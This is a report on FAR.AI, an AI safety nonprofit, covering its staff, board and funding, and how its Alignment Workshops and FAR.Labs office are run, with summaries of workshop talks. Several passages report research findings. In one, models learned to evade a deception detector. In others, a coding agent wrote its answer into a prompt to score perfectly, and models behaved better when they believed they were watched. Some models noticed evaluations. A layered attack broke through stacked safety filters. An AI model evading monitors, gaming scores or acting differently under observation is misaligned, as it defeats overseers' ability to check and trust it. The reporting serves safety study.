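# Who Runs FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops and the FAR.Labs Coworking Space

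## FAR.AI and the people in charge

FAR.AI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that researches the safety of artificial intelligence and brings together other people who work on it. Lindsay Murachver, its Head of Programs, runs the Alignment Workshops, a series of invitation-only research meetings that began in San Francisco in 2023. The eighth, which FAR.AI described in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), drew nearly 200 people in July 2026. Liz Ibarra, the Co-Working Space Manager, runs FAR.Labs, an office in downtown Berkeley that FAR.AI shares with other people and groups in the field. Both work under Adam Gleave, the co-founder and chief executive.

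Murachver heads a department that draws up agendas, finds speakers and sends invitations. Ibarra runs an office day to day, in a separate department under the chief operating officer, Boston Nyer.

The workshops take their name from AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers train a modern system rather than writing out its behavior as rules, and what it learns can differ from what they meant to teach. FAR.AI featured an example from its research on its home page in November 2026, *FAR.AI is a research & education non-profit*. Researchers trained models on realistic coding tasks while a detector checked the models' internal activity for signs of deception. Some models learned to evade the detector instead of becoming honest. They either changed their internal activity so the detector missed the deception, or wrote deceptive text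 with justifications that got past it. The researchers could suppress both behaviors by combining a penalty from the detector with a strong constraint on how far training could move the model from its starting behavior.

### What FAR.AI does besides convening

Gleave and Karl Berzins founded FAR.AI in July 2022. In a December 2023 update, *What's New at FAR.AI*, the organization described three pillars: research, the shared office, and field-building (increasing the number, skill and connections of people in a research field). According to the update, FAR.AI wanted to take up research agendas too large for a single academic and of little interest to a company. Its researchers had limited time, so it opened the office, FAR.Labs, in March 2023 to help other groups get started. Because the field was small relative to the problem, FAR.AI also began holding workshops for machine learning researchers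 who might join.

Research still employs more people than any other part of FAR.AI. Much of it concerns robustness, or how well a system holds up when someone tries to make it fail. In a 2025 project called STACK, FAR.AI's researchers attacked AI models protected by several layers of safety filters. An attack that worked through the filters one layer at a time succeeded in 71% of the catastrophic-risk scenarios they tried, while conventional attacks succeeded in none.

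FAR.AI also does this sort of testing for others. It is called red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Edward Yee, the Chief Growth Officer, leads the red team. In a July 2026 job advertisement for a Technical Program Manager, FAR.AI said that it tests models before release for developers such as OpenAI and does independent evaluations for governments, including the European Union's AI Office. FAR.AI also gives grants to academics and independent researchers.

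On its About page, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, the organization now arranges all this as a pipeline. As of November 3, 2026 the operating model has five parts:

- foundational research, which FAR.AI does in-house
- field building, through convenings and grants
- applied research, which takes the best ideas from the field and tries them at close to the scale of the leading models
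- adoption, which includes testing and consulting for frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable models), technical help for governments, and meetings of decision makers
- incentives, meaning public rankings of how safe different models are, and advice to governments

In the model, the Alignment Workshops fit best under field building, while meetings for policymakers fit better under adoption. FAR.Labs has no category of its own, although FAR.AI lists it as a program on its home page, next to grantmaking.

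FAR.AI writes that the purpose of the second part is to "build a broader research field around our initial ideas." A year earlier, in an advertisement for a *Senior Programs and Strategy Manager*, it had called itself "a trusted, neutral third party in both research and events." The two descriptions can both be true, and having in-house researchers surely helps when someone has to judge whether a proposed talk is any good. But FAR.AI promotes its own research ideas and tests models for some of the companies whose staff it invites, so it has a stake in what people discuss at its meetings. This doesn't show that FAR.AI has biased a program, but it is a reason to find out who inside the organization chooses the topics and the guests.

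### From one small team to two departments

In December 2023 FAR.AI had 12 full-time staff. Three of them made up the operations team, which supported the researchers, ran FAR.Labs and produced the events, including the Alignment Workshops.

The two separated as FAR.AI grew. By its own count, it had 17 full-time employees in October 2024, when it advertised for an *Operations Generalist*, more than 25 in August 2025 and more than 30 that autumn. On July 28, 2026, its staff page, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, listed 43 people, excluding outside collaborators, advisors and the board, with eight of them in the Events & Programs department. The Technical Program Manager advertisement of the same month put the total at more than 45.

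FAR.AI wants to keep growing. In August 2026 it was looking for a *Head of People* to increase its staff from 40 to more than 75 within twelve months. It had also given 75 as a goal a year earlier, so the deadline isn't firm. It also plans to expand the workshop series from two meetings a year to three, as it announced that January in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

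### Who decides what

Most of what outsiders can learn about these jobs comes from FAR.AI's staff pages and job advertisements. An advertisement describes the work the employer wanted done when hiring, and jobs change, so the chain of responsibility below may be out of date in places.

**Adam Gleave** is chief executive. The clearest sign of his influence on the workshops is the 2025 advertisement for the strategy manager, who was to report to Murachver, with a secondary ("dotted") line to Gleave. The manager would also work with FAR.AI's leaders to decide which new areas of research to invest in. When FAR.AI advertised a *Senior Programs & Strategy Manager* again in June 2026, it mentioned only the line to Murachver. Gleave may have stepped back from the content of events, or someone may just have shortened the text.

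Gleave's background is in research. His personal site, *Adam Gleave*, lists a 2022 doctorate in artificial intelligence from the University of California, Berkeley, supervised by Stuart Russell, and earlier work at Google DeepMind. He also sits on the boards of three other AI safety organizations: the Safe AI Forum, the London Initiative for Safe AI, and METR, which evaluates AI models. These connections matter when FAR.AI organizes meetings. Russell was one of the four scientists who convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in 2023, which FAR.AI organized with the Ditchley Foundation and CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. CHAI's executive director, Mark Nitzberg, is the only advisor listed on FAR.AI's staff page. FAR.AI was able to help bring together Turing Award winners when it was barely a year old, probably in part because Gleave already knew people who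 knew them.

Gleave's research interests also overlap with the workshops' themes. ARC Evals, now called METR, wrote in *Adam Gleave* that he wants techniques by which advanced systems will *verifiably* act on human preferences, including in situations their designers did not foresee. FAR.AI likewise emphasized the need for reliable measurements and enforceable standards in its summary of the Seoul workshop. Many other researchers share that concern, so the overlap is weak evidence that Gleave sets the theme.

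**Karl Berzins** is president. His profile, *Karl Berzins*, describes a career in management, most recently as head of strategy and acting chief operating officer at Advanced Navigation, an Australian robotics company. He was FAR.AI's chief operating officer by the end of 2023, and in August 2025 the organization advertised for a successor so that he could become president. FAR.AI has not published a description of the president's job. The closest it has come is in that advertisement, *Chief Operating Officer (COO)*, which lists coordinating with the president and chief executive on partnerships, funding and other growth opportunities among the new hire's duties. Berzins has no publicly described role in choosing workshop topics or running the office.

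**Boston Nyer** is FAR.AI's chief operating officer. He was previously head of business operations and treasurer at the charity evaluator GiveWell, where he managed more than $350 million a year, according to the profile *Boston Nyer*. The advertisement for his job put the chief operating officer in charge of every operational function: finance, personnel, business operations, compliance, legal matters, risk and the co-working space. That makes him the senior executive responsible for FAR.Labs. He is also supposed to support events and programs, but the advertisement does not put him in charge of them.

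**Lindsay Murachver** therefore probably reports to Gleave or Berzins, though FAR.AI has not said which. She joined in June 2024 from the Broad Institute of Harvard and MIT, a biomedical research center, where she managed events. In *Lindsay Murachver*, FAR.AI describes her background as communication and business management and does not mention AI research. This helps explain why FAR.AI wanted a strategy manager under her who had done research or worked closely with researchers.

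The strategy manager seems to make most of the decisions about content. In FAR.AI's June 2026 description of the job, the manager designs the agendas for a dozen or more events a year, proposes speakers, draws up invitation lists and manages the first round of invitations. The 2025 description also included running the application and selection process and dealing with funders and program committees. These committees consist of researchers, mostly from outside FAR.AI, whom it names as responsible for a workshop's program. The July 2026 staff page listed Al-Hussein Saqr as strategy manager.

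Other people handle logistics. FAR.AI expected its *Senior Project Manager (Events)* to choose venues, negotiate with suppliers, keep to the budget, arrange travel and registration, and take charge on the day. Annie Lehman-Ludwig and Helen Moser had that rank in July. Jessica Lim and Frances Lorenz were project managers, and Kulraj Chavda was the technical operations specialist. The eighth member of the department, Community Programs Manager Hale Guyer, runs events and partnerships across the field and, according to *Hale Guyer*, also supports FAR.Labs by finding resources and making introductions for its members and visitors.

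**Liz Ibarra** works in Operations, separately from the events staff. She previously supported workplace programs at OpenAI and Google, and FAR.AI writes in *Liz Ibarra* that she leads its "workplace experience strategy." The 2025 advertisement for a *Co-working Space Manager* lists more practical duties: ordering catering, controlling access to the building, dealing with cleaners and repairs, rearranging desks as the membership changes, showing visitors around, settling in new members and writing the office rules. FAR.AI wanted the manager in Berkeley five days a week but would let the events staff work remotely.

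The duties in that advertisement do not include choosing members. In 2023, when the office was taking about a quarter of FAR.AI's budget, FAR.AI advertised for a *Director of FAR Labs* to oversee applications, refine the membership criteria and shape the office's culture. The director was to report to the chief operating officer and work closely with the chief executive. The manager has much less of that authority. The advertised salaries give a rough idea of rank within FAR.AI today: $175,000 to $250,000 for the chief operating officer, $115,000 to $180,000 for the strategy manager in 2025, and $90,000 to $125,000 for the office manager.

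Ibarra's immediate superior is also not publicly documented. The chief operating officer was to manage the heads of finance, personnel and business operations directly, but the advertisement doesn't show where the office manager fits. Ibarra may report directly to Nyer or to the head of business operations. Karolina Walęcik led business operations in July and had become chief of staff by November 3.

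These titles change quickly, and FAR.AI has not always kept its website up to date. A March 2026 version of the staff page, also called *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, still listed Berzins as chief operating officer and Lim, who now works on events, as office manager. It listed only 31 staff when FAR.AI was telling applicants that it employed more than 40. The November About page confirms the current titles of Gleave, Berzins, Nyer and Murachver, but it shows only some of the staff. For Ibarra and most of the events team, the July list is the latest dated source.

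### The board

FAR.AI is a 501(c)(3), a US tax-exempt charity, so its board has final responsibility for its money and for appointing its chief executive. FAR.AI has published very little about what its board does. The chief operating officer's duties include preparing operational updates for the board as part of financial planning and reporting. Nothing public suggests that board members choose workshop guests or decide who gets a desk at FAR.Labs.

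The board's membership has changed recently. In both March and July 2026, FAR.AI listed Gleave, Lawrence Chan as secretary and Sawyer Bernath as treasurer. On November 3, its About page gave only Bri Treece the title of board member. The page lists a selection of people, so Treece most likely joined the other three. The profile *Sawyer Bernath* still gives Bernath's title as board member. FAR.AI's public pages do not make clear whether Chan remains on the board.

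Treece and Bernath both come from the community that FAR.AI brings together. Treece is co-founder and president of Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, and was previously chief operating officer of the Center for AI Safety, as FAR.AI notes in *Bri Treece*. Bernath directs operations at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and led the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative from 2019 to 2024. They know the field well enough to ask Gleave hard questions, but they are also his colleagues in a small community. At least as of July, Gleave also had a seat on the board that supervises him. This is fairly common among US nonprofits, but it leaves only two or three other people to oversee the chief executive.

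## How an Alignment Workshop is organized

FAR.AI runs the Alignment Workshops today, but it probably did not start them. *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* (2023), FAR.AI's page about the first meeting, credits "researchers from top industry AI labs and universities" with organizing the event, which took place on February 27 and 28, 2023. The organizers came from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, the University of Cambridge and New York University. FAR.AI, then seven months old, may have helped informally, but it does not claim a role in the meeting.

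By the second workshop, in New Orleans that December, FAR.AI was the host, as ChengCheng Tan wrote in *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (2024). It still shared the work with others. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, opened the meeting and set out its goals, and Gleave said in his talk, *AGI Safety*, that Dan Hendrycks, head of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, was a co-organizer. The host therefore changed at some point in 2023, but FAR.AI has not published an account of how or why.

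### The program committees

On its page about the second meeting, *New Orleans Alignment Workshop* (2023), FAR.AI does not name a program committee. It has named one for each of the six workshops since then:

- *Vienna Alignment Workshop* (2024): Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, Nitarshan Rajkumar (a co-founder of the UK government's AI Security Institute), Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin, and Gleave
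- *Bay Area Alignment Workshop* (2024): Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, Dawn Song of Berkeley, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Trager and Gleave
- *Singapore Alignment Workshop* (2025): Diyi Yang of Stanford, Ponnurangam Kumaraguru of IIIT Hyderabad in India, Hadfield-Menell and Gleave
- *San Diego Alignment Workshop* (2025): Adam Kalai of OpenAI, Roger Grosse of Anthropic and the University of Toronto, Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University, and Gleave
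- *London Alignment Workshop* (2026): Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and Gleave
- *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*: Kimin Lee of KAIST, a South Korean university, and Xudong Pan of Fudan University in Shanghai

In total, 18 people from outside FAR.AI served on these committees, two of them twice. Five of the 18 worked for a frontier lab. San Diego was the only workshop with two lab employees on its committee, and Singapore and Seoul had none.

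Gleave sat on every committee before the Seoul one, which had only two members, both based in East Asia. He could easily return for the next one.

At an academic conference, a program committee usually reads submissions and decides which to accept. FAR.AI has not said how much of this its own committees do, but its staff clearly do a lot of the organizing. In 2025 it advertised for a *Senior Programs and Strategy Manager* to handle agendas, speakers and applications, and to coordinate with the committees. The manager would also write a "theory of change" for each major event, explaining how it was supposed to improve AI safety, and set targets for who attended. If something went wrong on the day, the manager would replace speakers or rearrange the program.

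So the committees probably suggest topics and people, while FAR.AI's staff make most of the day-to-day decisions. Well-known committee members also help attract other well-known researchers. Some members speak at the meetings they help plan, as Kalai, Siddarth and Kasirzadeh did in San Diego and Krakovna did in London.

### Time and place

FAR.AI held five of the eight workshops alongside one of the three big machine learning conferences. The New Orleans and San Diego workshops came just before NeurIPS, the Vienna and Seoul workshops accompanied ICML, and the Singapore workshop took place the day before ICLR, according to *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). Thousands of researchers already travel to these conferences, so attending a nearby workshop adds only a day or two to their trip. This also makes it easier to attend for machine learning researchers who have not worked on alignment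 and might not travel overseas to hear about it. The San Francisco, Santa Cruz and London workshops were not paired with a conference, but all three took place in or near a city with many AI safety researchers.

Two workshops took place each year from 2023 to 2026. FAR.AI planned to move to three a year, but in mid-November 2026 its *Events* page listed two policy conferences for 2027, in Brussels and Washington, and no further Alignment Workshop.

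### Getting in

FAR.AI's staff draw up a list of people to invite. Anyone else can fill in the *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form*, which also covers the organization's weekly seminar and its specialized workshops. Applicants give their job and employer, choose one category for their work, and describe their research in one to three sentences. They say whether they currently do AI safety research, what is holding that research back, and which questions they would like to make progress on at the event. FAR.AI also strongly prefers that applicants include a Google Scholar profile, which lists a researcher's publications and citation counts.

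Applicants can also use the form to say what they are looking for and let FAR.AI pass their details to "select trusted partners," so it may be worth filling in even if they are unlikely to be invited.

FAR.AI tells applicants three times on the form not to expect a reply. It says only that it may get in touch if a person's background and interests fit an upcoming event. This saves its staff a lot of work, but unsuccessful applicants can't tell whether they have been rejected or are still being considered. FAR.AI does not publish how many applications it receives or what share it accepts.

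Kyungeun Lim, a former physicist who had worked on machine learning in industry, attended the London workshop in March 2026 while on ERA, an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. In *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), Lim estimated that FAR.AI had invited about 15% of the fellows who applied, and knew of about four from the same cohort. If both numbers are right, about 27 fellows applied. This is one person's estimate for one small group, and Lim does not explain how it was made. It also can't be generalized to all applicants. ERA was already highly selective (Lim puts its acceptance rate at under 1%), but most of its fellows were presumably new to the field, and an established professor may face very different odds.

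### Two days in London

The talks follow a fairly stable pattern. New Orleans had a keynote, 12 longer presentations and 25 lightning talks, which are short talks given one after another. Gleave explained there that the organizers had built the program around four research directions:

- oversight, or how to specify what a system should do
- robustness
- interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model and why it fails
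- governance, in the sense of technical standards and getting developers to follow them

The London workshop was similar in size and subject. FAR.AI's summary, *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), covers three opening and keynote talks, 12 main talks and 19 lightning talks.

Organizers have varied the rest of the schedule. The Vienna, Singapore and Seoul workshops each lasted one day, and the others lasted two. Tan reported in *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) that an informal "unconference" followed the main program. Participants at an unconference usually choose the sessions themselves. The San Diego workshop had one panel of organizations that fund alignment research and another of staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025).

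Lim, though, got most of the benefit from conversations. The talks served as a quick survey of the field, and the ten-minute ones were dense and well prepared. FAR.AI encouraged everyone to use SwapCard, an app that showed who was attending and let them book one-to-one meetings. Other participants began sending Lim invitations before the workshop opened. Lim had three or four scheduled meetings a day, plus a discussion group on interpretability and many unplanned conversations over coffee and meals.

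Lim was working on a test for "unlearning," which means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Existing tests examine the model's answers, so they can't distinguish a model that has lost the knowledge from one that still has it but doesn't show it. Lim wanted a test that looked inside the model, either at the weights, which are the numbers fixed during training, or at the activations, which the model computes afresh for each input. Lim asked one person after another why most researchers study activations, which could mislead because they depend on the particular input.

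Some researchers preferred activations, while others saw drawbacks to both and asked Lim what the test was meant to find out. Lim found that question more useful than any direct answer. Two people separately recommended the same researcher, who had thought about the problem for longer and criticized the project as if he were reviewing a paper. Over coffee, another researcher shared a paper in progress and suggested they might collaborate after the fellowship.

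This could save a newcomer weeks of reading and unanswered emails. Lim calls the account the impression of someone new to the field who had attended one workshop. Lim also got in, enjoyed it, and wrote about it within the month, so the account is better evidence of how the meetings work than of whether they change anyone's research.

### What participants may repeat

Everything at the London and Seoul workshops was off the record by default, including messages on the event's app. There were two exceptions. Participants could explicitly agree to let a journalist report a conversation, either naming them or "on background," which usually means without naming them. Speakers in the main room could also choose to go on the record, and the organizers would then tell the audience.

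This is stricter than the Chatham House Rule, which many policy meetings use and which lets participants repeat what they heard as long as they don't identify who said it. Journalists may still attend and walk around freely, but they must wear press badges and keep a press label on their profiles in the app. Only registered press and the organizers may conduct interviews for publication or write about the event for news organizations. Nobody may publish a photograph of a participant without consent, except for pictures of speakers during on-the-record talks. FAR.AI can remove people who break the rules and restrict them from future events.

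FAR.AI did not include these rules on its pages for earlier workshops, so it may have introduced them in 2026 or only started publishing them then. The ban on articles for news organizations doesn't seem to cover a personal blog post like Lim's, and Lim's post doesn't name anyone from the conversations it describes.

The talks are much more public. FAR.AI puts recordings on its YouTube channel and publishes a written summary of each workshop. The summaries for New Orleans and Singapore took eight and six weeks to appear, but the more recent ones for San Diego and London took two weeks each. Outsiders can therefore find out what the speakers claimed, but not what people said in the discussion groups or over lunch, where much of the useful work takes place if Lim's experience is typical.

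### Who pays

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, says it gave FAR.AI $166,500 for the New Orleans workshop. That is about $1,100 for each of the 149 participants, although the grant may not have covered all the costs.

Later grants are harder to assign to particular workshops. In April 2024 the same funder, Open Philanthropy, awarded $1.8 million over two years for FAR Futures, FAR.AI's name at the time for its events, outreach and other field-building programs (*FAR AI — AI Field Building*, 2024). Five workshops took place during those two years, but the money was also for other activities. FAR.AI also thanked sponsors for supporting the Singapore meeting.

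FAR.AI raised more than $30 million in 2025 to fund the whole organization, including the workshops. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the main funders as Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, backs the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI did not say how much each funder gave or how much would go to events.

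Its workshop pages do not give ticket prices, so they offer no way to tell how much of the cost participants cover themselves.

### How neutral is the host?

FAR.AI's claim to be a neutral third party is most convincing when it comes to the labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete for staff and customers, so each would have reason to be wary of a meeting run by another. FAR.AI doesn't sell a rival model. Lab and university researchers organized the first workshop themselves, so moving the series to a nonprofit probably made it more independent of the companies.

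The workshops are not fully independent of AI labs. Lab employees have sat on four of the six committees, and FAR.AI tests models for OpenAI. A committee member could, in principle, keep an embarrassing topic off the program, and FAR.AI has a reason not to upset OpenAI because it needs the company's cooperation. FAR.AI's event pages do not mention a conflict-of-interest rule that covers these situations.

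The published programs show little sign of this. The San Diego committee included OpenAI and Anthropic employees, but Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported there that every frontier model remained vulnerable to jailbreaks, or tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, showed that models increasingly notice when they are being evaluated, which makes the labs' own safety tests less informative. Anka Reuel, a Stanford academic, moderated the panel of lab staff.

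FAR.AI has also been willing to embarrass a lab in public. In July 2026, four months after a Google DeepMind researcher had served on the London committee, it announced that it had broken the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI held up in the same tests. Both companies had employees on the San Diego committee, which could look like favoritism, but Google had been represented on a committee too. Labs could still influence the workshops in less visible ways, since the program doesn't show which talks were never proposed or who was never invited.

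FAR.AI's claim to neutrality is weaker when it comes to ideas. In the same advertisement where it called itself neutral, FAR.AI told applicants that its events could "create new subfields and directly shape the research agenda," and that they fed into its grantmaking. Gleave opened the London workshop by arguing that AI needs engineering standards like those for bridges and nuclear plants. His examples of existing tools included layered defenses and detectors that look for deception inside a model, both subjects of FAR.AI's own research. In New Orleans he ended his talk by mentioning that FAR.AI was hiring. None of this is improper, but participants have reason to treat FAR.AI as one of the parties to the debate about what the field should work on.

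Keeping the workshops closed makes all this harder to judge, but there is still a reasonable case for it. A lab employee can admit to a peer at another company that a safety method isn't working without the press reporting it, and a government official can ask a basic question. Lim thought selection also helped newcomers, because everyone had met the same standard and so people started with some trust and were happy to talk regardless of seniority.

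The disadvantages fall mainly on people who don't attend. A preference for applicants with a Google Scholar profile favors those with a publication record, and invitation lists tend to favor people the organizers already know. FAR.AI could reduce this problem while keeping conversations private if it published how many people apply, how many it invites, how it chooses among them, and what its committees decide.

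## Who has attended and what came of it

The first Alignment Workshop had 80 participants, and the largest so far, in San Diego, had more than 300. FAR.AI's summaries include a headcount for each meeting but no guest list, so the speakers are the best public indication of who attends.

| Place | Date | Attached conference | Attendance | Leading speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | February 27–28, 2023 | None | 80 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike (OpenAI), Chris Olah (Anthropic), Paul Christiano (Alignment Research Center) |
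| New Orleans | December 10–11, 2023 | NeurIPS | 149 | Yoshua Bengio (Mila), Tim Lillicrap (Google DeepMind), Zico Kolter (Carnegie Mellon) |
| Vienna | July 21, 2024 | ICML | 129 | Stuart Russell (UC Berkeley), Jan Leike (Anthropic), Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind), Helen Toner (CSET) |
| Santa Cruz, California | October 24–25, 2024 | None | 160 | Anca Dragan (Google DeepMind), Beth Barnes (METR), Buck Shlegeris (Redwood Research) |
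| Singapore | April 23, 2025 | ICLR | Over 150 | Yoshua Bengio (Mila), Noam Brown (OpenAI), Zico Kolter (Carnegie Mellon) |
| San Diego | December 1–2, 2025 | NeurIPS | Over 300 | Yoshua Bengio (Mila), Sam Bowman (Anthropic), Dawn Song (UC Berkeley), Ben Buchanan (former White House adviser) |
| London | March 2–3, 2026 | None | Over 200 | Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind), Gillian Hadfield (Johns Hopkins), Matthieu Delescluse (EU AI Office) |
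| Seoul | July 6, 2026 | ICML | Nearly 200 | Noam Brown (OpenAI), Stephan Rabanser (Princeton), Jiayu Shen (Alibaba), Myuhng-Joo Kim (Korea's AI safety institute) |

The table counts only workshop participants. Tan reported that over 500 guests came to the evening social in New Orleans, but most of them can't have been at the workshop itself. About 250 people came to the social in Vienna, and nearly 100 joined the unconference the next day.

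The fairest comparisons are between workshops at the same conference. The San Diego workshop drew about twice as many people as the New Orleans one had two years earlier, and Seoul drew roughly 50% more than Vienna.

### How the speakers have changed

Three of the seven main speakers in San Francisco worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, opened the meeting with a talk on confronting the possibility of artificial general intelligence. Christiano explained how misaligned systems might take over, and Olah described how to look inside neural networks. *Alignment workshop talks*, the post that released the recordings, also lists 19 lightning talks, mostly by researchers at American universities and companies, and no speaker on the list represented a government.

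Government involvement in the workshops grew gradually. In Vienna, two staff members of the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) gave an update on its work. Three months later in Santa Cruz, a session covered policy in Washington, the UK, the European Union and China, according to *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024). At the London workshop, six of the 34 speakers came from the UK institute or the EU's AI Office.

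More researchers from Asia took part once FAR.AI held workshops there. Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua University in Beijing spoke in Singapore and again in Seoul, where the program also included speakers from Fudan University and Alibaba.

The big American labs have not withdrawn, though. The London workshop had eight speakers from Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters there, and none from OpenAI or Anthropic. Three months earlier, all three companies had sent people to San Diego. Location probably affects the mix of companies as much as any FAR.AI policy does.

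A stable core of participants has also formed. Stephen Casper, who studies how to test and protect AI models, spoke at all six workshops from Vienna to Seoul. Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, took part in five of the eight. Kimin Lee gave a lightning talk in Santa Cruz and helped plan Seoul less than two years later. The headcounts total nearly 1,400, but the number of different people must be a good deal lower. Having the same people return helps build a community but is less useful for finding people outside it.

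The talks show how views in the field have changed. In Vienna, Nanda argued that researchers could reverse-engineer a trained model much as they might a computer program. By the San Diego workshop, his team had stopped aiming for complete understanding and was looking for methods that helped with particular safety problems.

At the San Francisco workshop, Ajeya Cotra warned that a model's awareness of its own situation would make safety hard to measure. At the later San Diego workshop, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that the rate at which models recognized they were being tested had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models.

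### Seoul: what can a test score tell you?

At the opening of the Seoul workshop, Cynthia Chen asked Rabanser, Gleave and MIT's Dylan Hadfield-Menell why AI systems still fail in ordinary use when they now outperform people on most benchmarks, the standard tests of ability.

Rabanser argued that nobody should judge AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) on a single accuracy score, since regulators never approve aircraft, cars or nuclear plants that way. He proposed measuring consistency, robustness, predictability and operational safety. In his tests, accuracy rose steadily over recent generations of models while reliability barely changed. The models coped well when one of their tools failed but still had trouble when someone reworded a request.

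Gleave thought reliability had lagged for two reasons. Developers know that more computing power and data will improve a model's abilities, but they have no comparable method for improving reliability. Reliability is also hard to measure, because the failures that matter are rare. If an agent deletes a company's database once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks would miss the problem about 90% of the time.

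He wanted a technical standard that would give people more than 99% confidence that a system is safe. Developers would build systems from parts they could test separately, predict how those parts would behave and check the predictions, and examine the model's internals as well as its answers. The 99% figure doesn't mean much until someone defines a failure and specifies how many uses the guarantee covers. Doing so may be the hardest part of writing the standard.

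Gleave gave an example from FAR.AI's own red-teaming. Its testers now rarely get through every defense on the leading proprietary models, although they had recently done so with Gemini 3.1 Pro. More often they get through all but one layer of protection. The system passes the test, but a single new attack could defeat it.

Hadfield-Menell had asked a coding agent to improve the prompt for a small planning program. The agent wrote the solution into the prompt, so the program got a perfect result without doing any planning. He attributed this to developers training models on goals a computer can score automatically, which the models pursue at the expense of what people want. He admitted that he and the rest of the safety field had been slow to take this seriously.

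Brown showed how a score can also hide an improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 82% on a cybersecurity test, only three points more than its predecessor, yet people who used it noticed a large difference. The older model had spent longer thinking. When Brown plotted the scores against thinking time, the gap between the models was obvious (*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*).

Letting each model think until it stops improving doesn't solve this, because in data from the UK institute, the newest models were still getting better after tens of millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Brown therefore wanted evaluators to test at several levels of computing power and extrapolate. Otherwise, a model that looked harmless in a cheap test could become dangerous when someone paid for it to think longer.

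Brown works for OpenAI, so he was partly explaining why his employer's model was better than it looked. But the argument applies to any company's models, and it makes safety testing more expensive for OpenAI too. Extrapolation could also fail if a model improves abruptly beyond the largest budget anyone tried.

Lu Wang of the University of Michigan raised a different problem, that models may behave well because they think someone is watching. Wang gave models instructions that conflicted with their own values and compared how often they complied when they believed they were being watched and when they did not. The gap was wide and grew as Wang told them that monitoring was more likely, so the models seemed to be adjusting their behavior to the chance of being watched.

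#### Chinese speakers and three officials

Shen presented Alibaba's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. It turns six principles into 43 guidelines, and Alibaba revises it using expert reviews and public questionnaires. Shen said that checking a model against individual, clear rules was feasible but that checking it against the whole document remained an unsolved problem.

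Changyi Li of Fudan described a system that automatically builds situations in which an agent might misbehave. Many models that acted safely under normal conditions behaved badly under pressure, and the more capable ones sometimes did worse. Dong's method checks an agent's reasoning step by step, because an answer that looks correct, such as a medical diagnosis, may rest on bad reasoning.

Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, gave a good reason to include these people. Among the site's 20 most-downloaded authors, about 75% of downloads now go to models developed in China. A safety standard that only American companies knew about would miss much of what people run.

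The panel on government consisted of Lisa Soder of the EU's AI Office (speaking in a personal capacity), Cozmin Ududec of the UK institute, Kim from Korea, and Casper. It included no Chinese official. Casper explained that the main difference between the EU and UK bodies is that the EU office can compel companies to act and can fine them, while the UK institute tests models by invitation. He worried that other countries were copying these few templates before anyone knew which worked.

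Soder was more comfortable with governments converging on gathering information, which they had all decided to do when facing the same uncertainty, but thought identical rules everywhere would prevent useful experiments. Ududec added that governments need their own technical experts to tell what is missing from a company's safety report.

Kim's evidence for cooperation was a six-month joint study by Korea and Singapore. The two countries used separate testing systems to check whether AI agents leaked data in 12 scenarios, and both concluded that an agent can complete its task perfectly and still give away sensitive information.

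Kim wanted countries to agree on when a safety evaluation should be mandatory. Regulators often decide this by the amount of computing power used to train a model, which is easy to measure. But a small specialized model can be dangerous, and an ordinary one becomes riskier when someone gives it tools. Kim would also consider a model's abilities and autonomy, how widely people use it, what tools it can access, and how sensitive its field is.

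### The specialized workshops

FAR.AI's largest specialized workshops are its Technical Innovations for AI Policy conferences, which are for policymakers. It runs them in Washington with the think tanks Foundation for American Innovation, Center for a New American Security, and RAND. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025* (2025) reports that over 150 people came to the first conference, in 2025. Over 200 came to the second, in March 2026.

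The second conference covered some of the same problems as Seoul in terms a legislator could use. Anka Reuel of Stanford discussed an AI agent that screens people for benefits and reportedly gets 90% of cases right. Reuel showed that its real accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 100% once you allow for uncertainty in the test. According to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), Ben Bucknall of Oxford asked how a chatbot user could know which version of the model was answering. Companies can change versions without telling anyone, and a safety report on one version may not apply to the next.

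Engineers took up Bucknall's question seven weeks later at a verification workshop in San Francisco, which FAR.AI held with the Center for AI Safety. More than 100 people discussed how an outsider could check claims about an AI system without seeing its weights or other secrets. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes several ways to do it, each with drawbacks:

- Special features of a chip can attest to which software it is running, but users have to trust the manufacturer.
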